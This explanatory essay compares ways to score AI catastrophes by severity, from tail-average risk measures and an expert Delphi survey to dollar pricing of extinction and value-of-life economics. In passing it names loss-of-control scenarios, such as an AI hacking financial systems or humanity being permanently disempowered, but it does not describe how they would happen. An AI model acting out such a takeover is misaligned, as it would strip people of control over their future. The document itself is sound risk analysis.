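# Scoring how bad AI catastrophes are: extinction, permanent disempowerment and recoverable disasters on one scale

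## Why does a tail average need a severity scale when a probability cap does not?

Severity scoring means giving numbers to bad outcomes so that people can compare them and weigh them against their probabilities. Insurers and safety engineers do it routinely, usually in money or deaths. Catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence are harder to score because they differ in kind as well as in size. An AI-assisted pandemic might kill ten million people and leave a world that recovers. A worse event might kill about 99 percent of humanity (near-extinction) or everyone. Humans might also survive in good health but permanently lose the ability to shape their collective future. This outcome, called permanent disempowerment, would score zero on a scale that counts only deaths.

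To limit such risks, a government or laboratory can cap the probability that any catastrophe happens, for example at 1 percent. It can instead limit the tail average, which is how bad outcomes are, on average, in the worst 1 percent of cases. A probability cap requires a definition of catastrophe and an estimate of its probability. A limit on the tail average also requires a number for how bad each catastrophe is, and the choice of numbers can reverse the decision.

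### Caps and value-at-risk

The loss, *L*, is the severity score of the outcome that occurs. It is zero if there is no catastrophe and higher for worse outcomes. Because the outcome is uncertain, *L* has a probability distribution. A probability cap, which engineers call a chance constraint, requires the probability that *L* exceeds some threshold to stay below a chosen limit.

Banks more often express the same idea as value-at-risk (VaR). The 99 percent VaR is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with at least 99 percent probability. *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) states that the loss stays within a threshold with at least 99 percent probability exactly when the 99 percent VaR is no higher than that threshold.

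To see how such a rule works, suppose that 8 billion people are alive and a government must choose between two policies on AI development.

| Outcome | Deaths | Probability under policy A | Probability under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0 | 99% | 99% |
| Recoverable disaster | 10 million | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Near-extinction | 7.92 billion | 0 | 0.5% |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 0.1% | 0 |

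Both policies carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, so a cap on catastrophe passes both or fails both. Value-at-risk does no better. The 99 percent line falls exactly between "no catastrophe" and the ten-million-death disaster, which makes the value-at-risk zero under either policy. (Some authors also use an "upper" value-at-risk, which takes the other end of the gap. It is 10 million deaths under either policy.)

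Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, criticizes chance constraints in general because the small probability of failure they allow does not indicate whether a failure would be "merely inconvenience or a disaster."

### The tail average

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the technical name for the tail average. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, defined it for smoothly distributed losses as the expected loss given that the loss reaches the value-at-risk or exceeds it. They showed that one formula yields it directly. At confidence level *a*,

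CVaR = min over *c* of { *c* + E[max(*L* − *c*, 0)] / (1 − *a*) }.

Here *c* is a trial threshold, max(*L* − *c*, 0) is the amount by which the loss overshoots it, or zero if it does not, and E is the expected value. At the 99 percent level, dividing by 1 − *a* multiplies the expected overshoot by 100. For policy A, with deaths as the score, a threshold of zero gives an expected overshoot of 8.09 million deaths, so the total is 809 million. A threshold of 1 billion gives a higher total, 1 billion plus 700 million. No threshold gives less than 809 million, so that is A's tail average. Averaging the worst 1 percent of cases directly gives the same figure, since nine-tenths of them bring 10 million deaths and one-tenth bring 8 billion.

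Catastrophe scenarios usually consist of a few separate outcomes, each with its own probability, and the probability of one outcome may straddle the 99 percent line. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the definition of the tail average to such cases by counting only as much of that probability as fills the tail. Suppose a variant of policy A has a 1.9 percent chance of ten million deaths and the same 0.1 percent chance of extinction. Its worst 1 percent contains the whole chance of extinction and 0.9 points of the 1.9, so the tail average is again 809 million. The formula above gives this result without adjustment. The tail average therefore has a gap too, because it misses a doubling in the chance of catastrophe that a cap would detect.

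Risk managers like tail averages partly because of how these averages combine across risks. Suppose two independent AI projects each have a 0.9 percent chance of killing ten million people. Each has a 99 percent value-at-risk of zero and passes a 1 percent cap. Together they have about a 1.8 percent chance of at least one disaster, so their joint value-at-risk is ten million deaths, although the separate values sum to zero. The tail average of combined risks never exceeds the sum of their separate tail averages. Here, each project has a tail average of 9 million deaths, and the pair has one of about 10 million, less than the sum of 18 million. Mathematicians require this property, among others, of a coherent measure of risk, and value-at-risk lacks it.

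Unlike the cap, the tail average distinguishes policy A from policy B. In the worst 1 percent of outcomes under B, 10 million deaths and 7.92 billion deaths are equally likely, so the average is 3.965 billion. The average under A is 0.809 billion, which makes B almost five times as bad by this measure.

### Order and size

That verdict rests on the table's unstated assumption that deaths measure how bad each outcome is. By that measure, extinction is about 1 percent worse than near-extinction. Many people would reject that even if they accepted every probability.

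The disagreement is about which kind of scale is in use. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores has meaning. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal because they show who beat whom but not by how much. The five-level severity tables common in risk management are also ordinal, even when the levels are numbered. On a cardinal scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the sizes of the gaps between scores also have meaning. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the unit and the zero point, for example, but a gap twice as large as another stays twice as large.

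A probability cap with a fixed threshold does not even require ranking the catastrophes. Jiang and Chen point out that multiplying the margin by which each scenario passes or misses the threshold by a different positive number leaves the constraint unchanged, because no scenario crosses the threshold. An analyst could score extinction *below* ten million deaths, and the cap would give the same result as long as both still counted as catastrophes. The same multiplication does change a tail average. Optimisers often use CVaR, a tail average, as a computable approximation of a chance constraint, which is a probability cap, and Jiang and Chen tune the multipliers to make the approximation closer. Someone scoring catastrophes is not free to adjust the magnitudes in this way, because they represent ethical judgements about how bad each outcome is.

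Value-at-risk requires only that outcomes be ranked by severity. The economist Charles Manski proved this for quantiles in general, and value-at-risk is a quantile (Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, writes of utilities to maximise where risk managers write of losses to limit). If we replace every score using a rule that preserves the order, the chance that the loss is at or below a given score stays the same once both are converted. The 99th percentile of the new scores is therefore the old 99th percentile, converted, and a policy that had the higher value-at-risk before the conversion cannot have the lower one afterwards. Manski shows the same for a rule that looks only at the probability of passing a fixed value, provided that value is converted too. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* extends the idea from individual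 choice to social planning, with health spending as the application, and a large part of the attraction is that it doesn't require cardinal scores.

Far fewer changes of scale preserve rankings by tail average. Doubling every score doubles the tail average, and adding ten to every score adds ten to it, as follows from the properties that Rockafellar and Uryasev establish. A change of unit or zero point therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but no other kind of change is safe in general. If a policy has exactly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, its worst 1 percent of outcomes are the catastrophes, and its tail average is their expected score. Rankings by expected score depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, so any conversion that stretches one gap more than another will reverse the ranking of some pair of these policies.

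Policies A and B are such a pair:

| Scores for 10 million deaths, near-extinction, extinction | Tail average, A | Tail average, B | Worse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 7.92, 8 (deaths in billions) | 0.809 | 3.965 | B |
| 1, 2, 3 (rank order) | 1.2 | 1.5 | B |
| 1, 2, 7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | A |
| 0.01, 7.92, 79.2 (extinction ten times near-extinction) | 7.929 | 3.965 | A |

All four rows rank the outcomes in the same order, so they would be the same scale if only order mattered, but they lead to opposite choices.

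### Where the choice turns

Because "no catastrophe" sits at zero by convention, only the unit remains free, and the scale comes down to ratios. Set the score of near-extinction at 1, that of the ten-million-death disaster at *s*, and that of extinction at *R*. The number *R* is then the severity ratio, the score of extinction divided by the score of near-extinction. Policy A's tail average is 0.9*s* + 0.1*R* and policy B's is 0.5*s* + 0.5. Policy A is worse whenever

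*R* > 5 − 4*s*.

On a death count, *s* is about 0.001, so the switch comes at a ratio of almost exactly five. The death count puts *R* at 1.01, far below the switch. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as near-extinction and someone who thinks it is a million times as bad should both choose B, so their disagreement doesn't affect this decision.

The switch comes at five because near-extinction under B is five times as likely as extinction under A. If A's chance of extinction were 0.01 percent, and the ten-million-death disaster made up the rest of its 1 percent, the switch would come at about fifty. So how precisely we need to know the severity ratio depends on the policies being compared, and a rough answer, such as "above a hundred" or "below two", is often enough.

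The choice of threshold for a probability cap can decide which policy looks worse. Under a cap on events that kill more than a billion people, B looks worse, because its probability is 0.5 percent and A's is 0.1 percent. Under a cap on extinction, A looks worse, because its probability is 0.1 percent and B's is zero. A regulator can apply either cap without a cardinal scale. But to justify setting the threshold at extinction, or making the limit on extinction fifty times as strict as the limit on smaller disasters, the regulator has to judge how much worse extinction is than those disasters.

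Manski notes that his ordinal rules produce too many ties. If the government could turn A's entire chance of extinction into a further chance of ten million deaths, that would plainly be an improvement, but the chance of catastrophe and the 99 percent value-at-risk would not change. He breaks such ties with a second quantile and, if necessary, a third, which is enough to make plain improvements count. But this does not settle whether A or B is better, because the ranking depends on which quantile breaks the tie. At the 99.7 percent level, the value-at-risk is 10 million deaths for A and 7.92 billion for B. At 99.95 percent, it is 8 billion for A and 7.92 billion for B. The order of outcomes alone gives no reason to prefer one level to the other.

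There is still a serious case for leaving out the far tail. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, observe that the largest loss can increase greatly without changing the value-at-risk, and they count this as an advantage when the model of the tail is poor. Estimates of value-at-risk are statistically more stable, and tail averages can mislead badly when the extreme losses are estimated wrongly. Nobody has data on the frequency of AI-caused extinction, so this warning applies here with some force. But they also give the counterexample of a trader who sells options without cover and so has a very small chance of an enormous loss, which value-at-risk may miss entirely. Policy A carries the same kind of risk. Dropping extreme cases makes sense when they are probably noise in the data, but much less sense when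 the rule exists because of them.

In most applications, severity numbers are easy to assign because losses have a natural unit. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies both measures to AI in a logistics chain, from demand forecasting through warehouse picking to delivery. The difficulty there is a lack of failure data, which Perrier addresses by borrowing distributions from comparable machinery and adding a small chance of extreme failure. The losses are measured as costs or delays, so a ten-hour delay is twice as large a loss as a five-hour one.

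### One probability for several outcomes

Public discussion of AI risk mostly uses a single probability. Researchers and executives quote their "p(doom)", a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe or some other doomsday. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports figures of 10 to 20 percent from computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, around 20 percent from Elon Musk and 99.99 percent from safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton calls such estimates wild guesses. They also differ because the speakers do not all mean the same event. According to Axios, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

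A p(doom) figure can at least serve as the basis for a cap once the speaker says which outcomes it covers. If doom means only extinction, policy A has a p(doom) of 0.1 percent and policy B has a p(doom) of zero. If doom also includes collapse, which surely covers a world with 99 percent of its people dead, A stays at 0.1 percent and B rises to 0.5 percent. Two people who agree on every probability in the example could still rank the policies in opposite orders because they define doom differently.

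The single figure is not enough to calculate a tail average, because it merges outcomes that may deserve very different scores. High estimates create another problem, because a large fall in probability may not change the tail average. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that when the probability of the worst possible outcome is greater than that of the tail, the tail average equals the score of that outcome. If extinction is the worst outcome and its probability were 20 percent, the worst 1 percent of cases would all be extinction. A policy that cut the probability from 20 percent to 2 percent would not change the tail average, however high the score. Someone who holds such estimates needs a wider tail or an average over all cases, and both also require severity scores.

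Death counts, the obvious source for the scores, give a severity ratio of 1.01. A ratio above five has to reflect something besides the number of people killed. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's well-known comparison of 99 percent with 100 percent mortality, that something is the future that extinction would cut off. Other views of what makes a catastrophe bad give other ratios, so choosing between A and B requires first deciding where the severity numbers should come from.

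## How do existing scales score the worst AI outcomes?

Several organisations already rate AI harms by severity. A regulator could use one of these scales to calculate a tail average only if it gives near-extinction, extinction and permanent disempowerment separate scores, and if the gaps between scores reflect how much worse one outcome is than another.

### Five levels of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, is the largest comparison of AI risks by severity. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer over several rounds and see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons in between. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems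 with dangerous capabilities. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no further measures aimed at AI, and once for a world in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. MIT FutureTech has published the full grid, which defines each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them are enough to show how it works:

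| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
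| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts used the highest level that any of them reached.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. With pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. All 24 stayed above 5 percent. The panel did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs, and adding these figures would overstate it if the catastrophes overlap, as they probably do. The individual figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme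 outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

### Why the average level is not a measure of harm

The study ranks risks by mean severity, which is the sum of each level number (1 to 5) multiplied by its probability. This treats the levels as equally spaced, so going from a minor injury to a serious one adds one point, the same as going from half a million deaths to the end of humanity.

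The spacing affects the study's own ranking. The last column below shows what happens to the five most severe risks under business as usual if "catastrophic" is numbered 10 instead of 5, with the other levels unchanged.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm | Published mean | Mean with top level at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 3.49 | 4.57 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 3.49 | 4.54 |
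| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 3.47 | 4.37 |
| False information | 12.8% | 3.44 | 4.08 |

The three-way tie at the top disappears, and power centralisation overtakes competitive dynamics (the race between AI developers or states). The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates (the 95 percent interval for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0 to 21.6 percent), so neither order is very reliable. But the experts' probabilities are the same in both columns, and the order changed because an arbitrary label changed.

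Precautions lowered mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk, but this effect is just as hard to interpret. A fall of 0.44 points could mean a 44 percent chance of a negligible harm instead of a minor one, or of a severe harm instead of a catastrophic one.

The survey's probabilities do not have this weakness. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, finds no clear relationship between the panel's estimated likelihood that a risk causes severe or catastrophic harm and how often the companies acknowledge that risk. The comparison uses a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the risks on each list, and renumbering the levels would not change the result.

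### An open-ended top level

A tail average of the level numbers would be useless, because every risk has more than a 5 percent chance of reaching level 5, even with precautions. The tail average is therefore exactly 5 for all 24 risks in both scenarios, although the panel thought that precautions would cut the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points, to 12 percent. Widening the tail to, say, the worst 20 percent of cases would show that improvement but still not separate a disaster that kills two million people from extinction. Policies A and B from the previous section also both score 5, because ten million deaths, near-extinction and extinction all belong to the top level.

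To replace the level numbers with deaths, an analyst would need to know how the probability is spread within the top level, which runs from one million deaths to eight billion. Saeri and colleagues provide some evidence by comparing their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, where "catastrophe" meant about 800 million deaths. Forecasters there put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. At the higher figure, 35 percent of the worst 1 percent of cases would kill between 800 million and 8 billion people, and the rest would kill fewer. The average death toll across that worst 1 percent could then be anything from 280 million to 3.3 billion. This twelvefold range is too wide for many decisions, even if the forecasters are right.

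The top level also mixes different kinds of harm. It puts authoritarian lock-in, the closest the grid comes to permanent disempowerment, alongside a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that lock-in may belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. They say that fixing the grid would take a separate Delphi study on the severity scale.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported AI incidents for 13 kinds of harm on a related five-level scale. Its makers warn that rating incidents one at a time misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. Such a scale could also miss humans gradually losing control of their future without any single dramatic event.

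### Extinction in dollars

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has scored scenarios in money instead of levels. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) read 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which humans lose control of AI systems, but only 12 were concrete enough to price. They priced a scenario in which an AI hacks financial systems and steals billions of dollars at $3 billion. They priced one in which an AI helps terrorists release biological weapons around the world at $14.4 trillion, by analogy with COVID-19. Four scenarios ended in human extinction, and they priced each at $543.5 trillion.

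The amounts differ so much that an ordinary chart would squash most of them into one corner. Stix and colleagues therefore convert them into scores from 0 to 100 with a logarithm:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points, so going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds as much as going from $55 trillion to $550 trillion. A score of 62, or $1.4 billion, separates "deviation" from the more serious "bounded" loss of control, which causes serious harm that people can eventually contain. Stix and colleagues set that threshold by adjusting $1 billion for inflation. They took the figure from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least that much. The worst category, "strict" loss of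 control, is maximally severe and permanent, as extinction is.

The extinction figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages two numbers that measure different things. One is a $600 trillion estimate that Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, published in 2004, using $50,000 as the value of a statistical life. The other is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the reasoning that extinction would destroy all of it. The two numbers seem to be close by coincidence. At $50,000 a life, $600 trillion corresponds to 12 billion people, and the eight billion people now alive would give only $400 trillion. Using total wealth also means that extinction counts as worse whenever share prices rise.

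If we accept the $550 trillion and assume that dollars track deaths, the logarithm almost erases the differences at the top:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| One death | 33 |
| 10 million deaths | 80.3 |
| 99 percent mortality | 99.97 |
| Extinction | 100 |

On this scale, extinction scores only 0.03 points higher than near-extinction and three times as high as one death. This compression is harmless on a chart, but averaging the scores leads to absurd advice. Suppose one policy has a 1 percent chance of killing ten million people, and another has a 0.7 percent chance of extinction and otherwise causes no harm. Averaged over the worst 1 percent of outcomes, the first policy scores 80.3 and the second scores 70, so the policy that risks extinction looks safer. Measured in deaths, the same averages are 10 million and 5.6 billion.

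An analyst can avoid this by converting the scores back into dollars before averaging. Dollars are a cardinal scale, so their tail average is easy to calculate. But if dollar losses are proportional to deaths, the severity ratio is 1.01 again, the same as with a simple death count.

Stix and colleagues did not design the scores to be averaged. They call the units arbitrary and invite better methods, such as rating the damage to each affected person's health from 0 to 1. Their chart has a second axis for persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun, which could in principle have distinguished permanent losses from recoverable ones. But because they lack data, they use the same dollar estimate on both axes, so the second adds no information.

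Stix and colleagues don't score permanent disempowerment separately because they consider it too uncertain, but two of their four extinction scenarios come from works about disempowerment. Dung defines it as a condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and argues that extinction is its most likely form. Carlsmith calls extinction one salient route to it. Both scenarios receive the full $543.5 trillion. A world of eight billion healthy people with no say in their future could be placed on the chart only by pricing it as though everyone had died. Stix and colleagues also found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe elsewhere, so they drew that boundary for illustration only.

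### Thresholds in law and company policy

Laws and company policies usually define severe harm by setting a minimum. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI still uses this framework, and announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The framework may soon change, since two weeks earlier OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" it.

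A lower threshold applies to OpenAI's legal duties. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

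Other rules describe severity in words. According to Stix and colleagues, the EU code counts a risk as systemic only if it has a "significant impact on the Union market" and can spread at scale. Google DeepMind (2025), announcing an update to its safety framework, referred to expected harm "at severe scale" when discussing AI systems that manipulate people.

Any of these definitions could support a probability cap, but none of the numerical ones scores harm above its minimum. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as a disaster with 50 deaths, but both would simply count as crossing the 50-death threshold. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels describe what a model can do, not how much harm follows. The *Preparedness Framework* takes some account of permanence, since it tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, but it doesn't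 measure how much worse permanent harm is.

Thresholds that combine deaths and money also show how far apart a common scale would have to bring people. Dividing the dollar figure by the number of deaths gives a rough exchange rate:

| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands (or grave injuries) | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |
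| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| MIT survey, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Even within the MIT grid, the implied dollar value of a death varies. The "substantial" level starts at one death or $1 million, while the "severe" level ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is only $10,000 per death. This matters little for a threshold, because either condition is enough to cross it. But a tail average needs a single rate for converting between deaths and dollars, because the worst 1 percent of cases might include both a pandemic and a financial collapse.

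### The case for coarse levels

Professional risk assessors have good reasons to prefer broad categories. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how accidents unfold and estimate how likely and how harmful they are. Engineers can often base these estimates on the failure rates of parts such as valves and pumps. But an AI system does not break down neatly into parts with known failure rates, and the most harmful events have little or no history. Because the evidence cannot support precise numbers, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

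The argument for broad levels is strong. An assessor may be able to say that an engineered pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, but not whether it would kill 20 million or 60 million. Broad levels also let Saeri and colleagues collect busy people's judgements on 24 very different risks. And an exact figure can hide a lot of doubt. Stix and colleagues estimate that a scenario in which a security AI paralyses American infrastructure would cost $13.3 trillion, but their range runs from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion.

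Assessors can also compute a tail average from coarse bands, as long as each band covers a stated range of severity. The average is then a range too, which is sometimes precise enough to choose between policies. Policy A is worse than policy B if extinction is more than about five times as bad as near-extinction. If an assessor puts both outcomes in the same tenfold band, extinction could be anything up to ten times as bad, so the assessor can't tell which policy is worse. If the assessor puts extinction two bands higher, it is at least ten times as bad, so A is worse.

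The existing levels are therefore unsuitable more because the top one has no upper limit than because they are wide. MIT FutureTech could divide its top level at 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion deaths, and add separate levels for extinction and permanent disempowerment, without asking experts for false precision. Someone would still have to decide how far above near-extinction to place extinction. The two fall in the same band when scored by deaths alone, and none of these scales includes a reason to place extinction higher.

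## How bad is extinction if only the people now alive are counted?

The most modest way to score extinction is to count only the harm to people now alive. An analyst can measure that harm by their deaths (about 8 billion), the years of life they would lose, or the money they would pay to avoid the risk. Almost anyone can accept this score as a minimum, because it doesn't depend on whether people who are never born lose anything. It is high enough to justify heavy spending on safety, but by this measure extinction is only slightly worse than near-extinction.

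### The price of a small risk

Governments put a price on deaths when they decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth building. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists get such figures by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require for dangerous work (Shulman and Thornley, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*). The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

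Multiplying $10 million by 8 billion people gives $80 quadrillion, more than 160 times the $487 trillion that Apollo Research used for the world's total wealth. Part of the excess comes from applying an American price to everyone, since poorer people can afford to pay less for safety, but adjusting for income does not remove it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. If the same multiple held everywhere, the lives of everyone on Earth would be worth about 180 years of the world's consumption, while the world's wealth equals only a few years of its output.

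The total is so large because it takes the price people put on small risks and applies it to certain death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death may not have the $10 million that the same rate implies for avoiding certain death. Parson (2007) notes in *The Big One* that in consistent models of choice the value of life is constant only for small risks, typically those below about 1 in 1,000. Budgets limit what people can pay well before death is certain. By Jones's figures, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $10 million a life is worth $100,000, which is already more than the average American produces in a year.

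So nobody could pay $80 quadrillion for survival. The figure makes more sense as an exchange rate, in which each one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as a loss of about $80 billion to the present generation. That works for comparing policies that change small risks. It works less well in a tail average, where the risks can be large. In the worst 1 percent of cases under policy A, from the first section, the chance of extinction is 10 percent, far above the range where the price holds. Dollar scores in a tail average therefore measure severity, not what the public would pay. If every life has the same price, the price cancels out when scores are compared.

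### Posner's discount

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner valued the loss from extinction at $600 trillion, less than a hundredth of $80 quadrillion. Parson's review of the book explains that this figure counts 12 billion lives, which is 6 billion deaths doubled to allow for future lives that would not be lived. Half the total is therefore for future people.

Posner arrived at $50,000 per life by dividing the usual value by a hundred for risks of death below one in a million. He argued that studies of people's choices do not cover such tiny risks and that people tend to ignore them. Parson finds neither point persuasive. At $5 million a life, someone would pay no more than a few dollars to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Studies could easily miss such small payments, so their absence does not show that the price per life falls. People also overestimate some tiny risks, especially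 those they dread. Posner also argued that because willingness to pay behaves irregularly for large risks, it might do so for very small ones, but the standard models that produce the irregularity for large risks do not produce it for very small ones.

The discount also makes the figure useless as a severity score. Posner priced an asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, five times his $600 trillion for extinction, because that strike was likely enough to qualify for an ordinary price of $2 million a life. He priced a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, which Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* breaks down as $7 million a life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. Killing everyone therefore scores as less bad than killing 100 million Americans. A severity score should describe only the outcome, but Posner's method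 counts a low probability twice, in the price of a life and again when he multiplies the loss by its chance of happening. Parson estimates that a conventional value of life would raise the $600 trillion by a factor of 40 to 100.

Posner's separate prices for Americans and for people in general raise another difficulty, which is that the price put on a life can depend on wealth. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012) compare the statistical-life method with other ways of valuing reductions in risk, including one that simply adds up welfare and two that give priority to the worse off. They examine how sensitive the methods are to wealth, among other properties, and show that the other methods need not rank policies in the same way. Wealth could even affect the severity ratio. Suppose the 1 percent who survived a near-extinction were rich and accounted for a fifth of the world's consumption, and that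 the price of a life rose in proportion to consumption. Near-extinction would then destroy only 80 percent of the dollar total, and the ratio would be 1.25 instead of 1.01, though few people would accept the survivors' wealth as a reason for thinking extinction worse.

### How much should the present generation spend?

Jones avoids the problem of the marginal price by working with utility, a measure of how much people value what they have. He imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and efforts to reduce a single, one-time risk of extinction from AI. The more they spend on safety, the more each further dollar of lost consumption hurts, so the model never requires anyone to pay more than they earn. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

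*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, *v* is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With deliberately low values of 1 percent for *δ*, 180 for *v* and 0.01 for *η*, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

In his main estimate, Jones gives future generations no weight and assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of ten years without safety spending. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of this risk, and that no amount of spending could remove more than half. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent.

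Most of these inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. He varied the initial risk from zero to 2 percent, the share of that risk that spending could remove from zero to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent, so small positive amounts were rarely best. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. If the initial risk in the main estimate were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, for example, the best amount would be zero. Jones has to assume how much spending reduces the risk, so a sceptic who doubts that it helps much can reject his conclusion without disputing the value of life.

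The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, presents Jones's result as a reason for economists to take extinction seriously. Leigh attributes the 8 percent figure to Jones's baseline, but it is the average across the simulations. He also argues that extinction differs in kind from other disasters. He writes society's welfare as the sum of people's utility over time, with the utility at each moment multiplied by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A war or pandemic lowers utility for a while, whereas extinction sets the survival term to 0 permanently and so removes all later utility from the sum.

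Whether a sum of utility rates extinction as much worse than near-extinction depends on whose utility it includes. If it includes only people now alive, killing 99 percent of them destroys about 99 percent of the total, whereas if later generations also count, a catastrophe whose survivors recover may preserve most of it. Leigh accepts that much of extinction's moral significance depends on this distinction.

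In Jones's main estimate, the typical person faces some chance of dying, and it makes no difference to them whether everyone else dies too. A 1 percent chance that everyone dies would therefore justify the same spending as the certainty that a random 1 percent of people will die. This lets him compare AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. His model supports spending a lot to prevent AI catastrophes, but it provides no reason to score extinction far above near-extinction.

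Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion using the methods that US agencies apply to ordinary safety rules. They consider catastrophes in which AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war kill at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates, they put an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1 percent. They propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine prototypes, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

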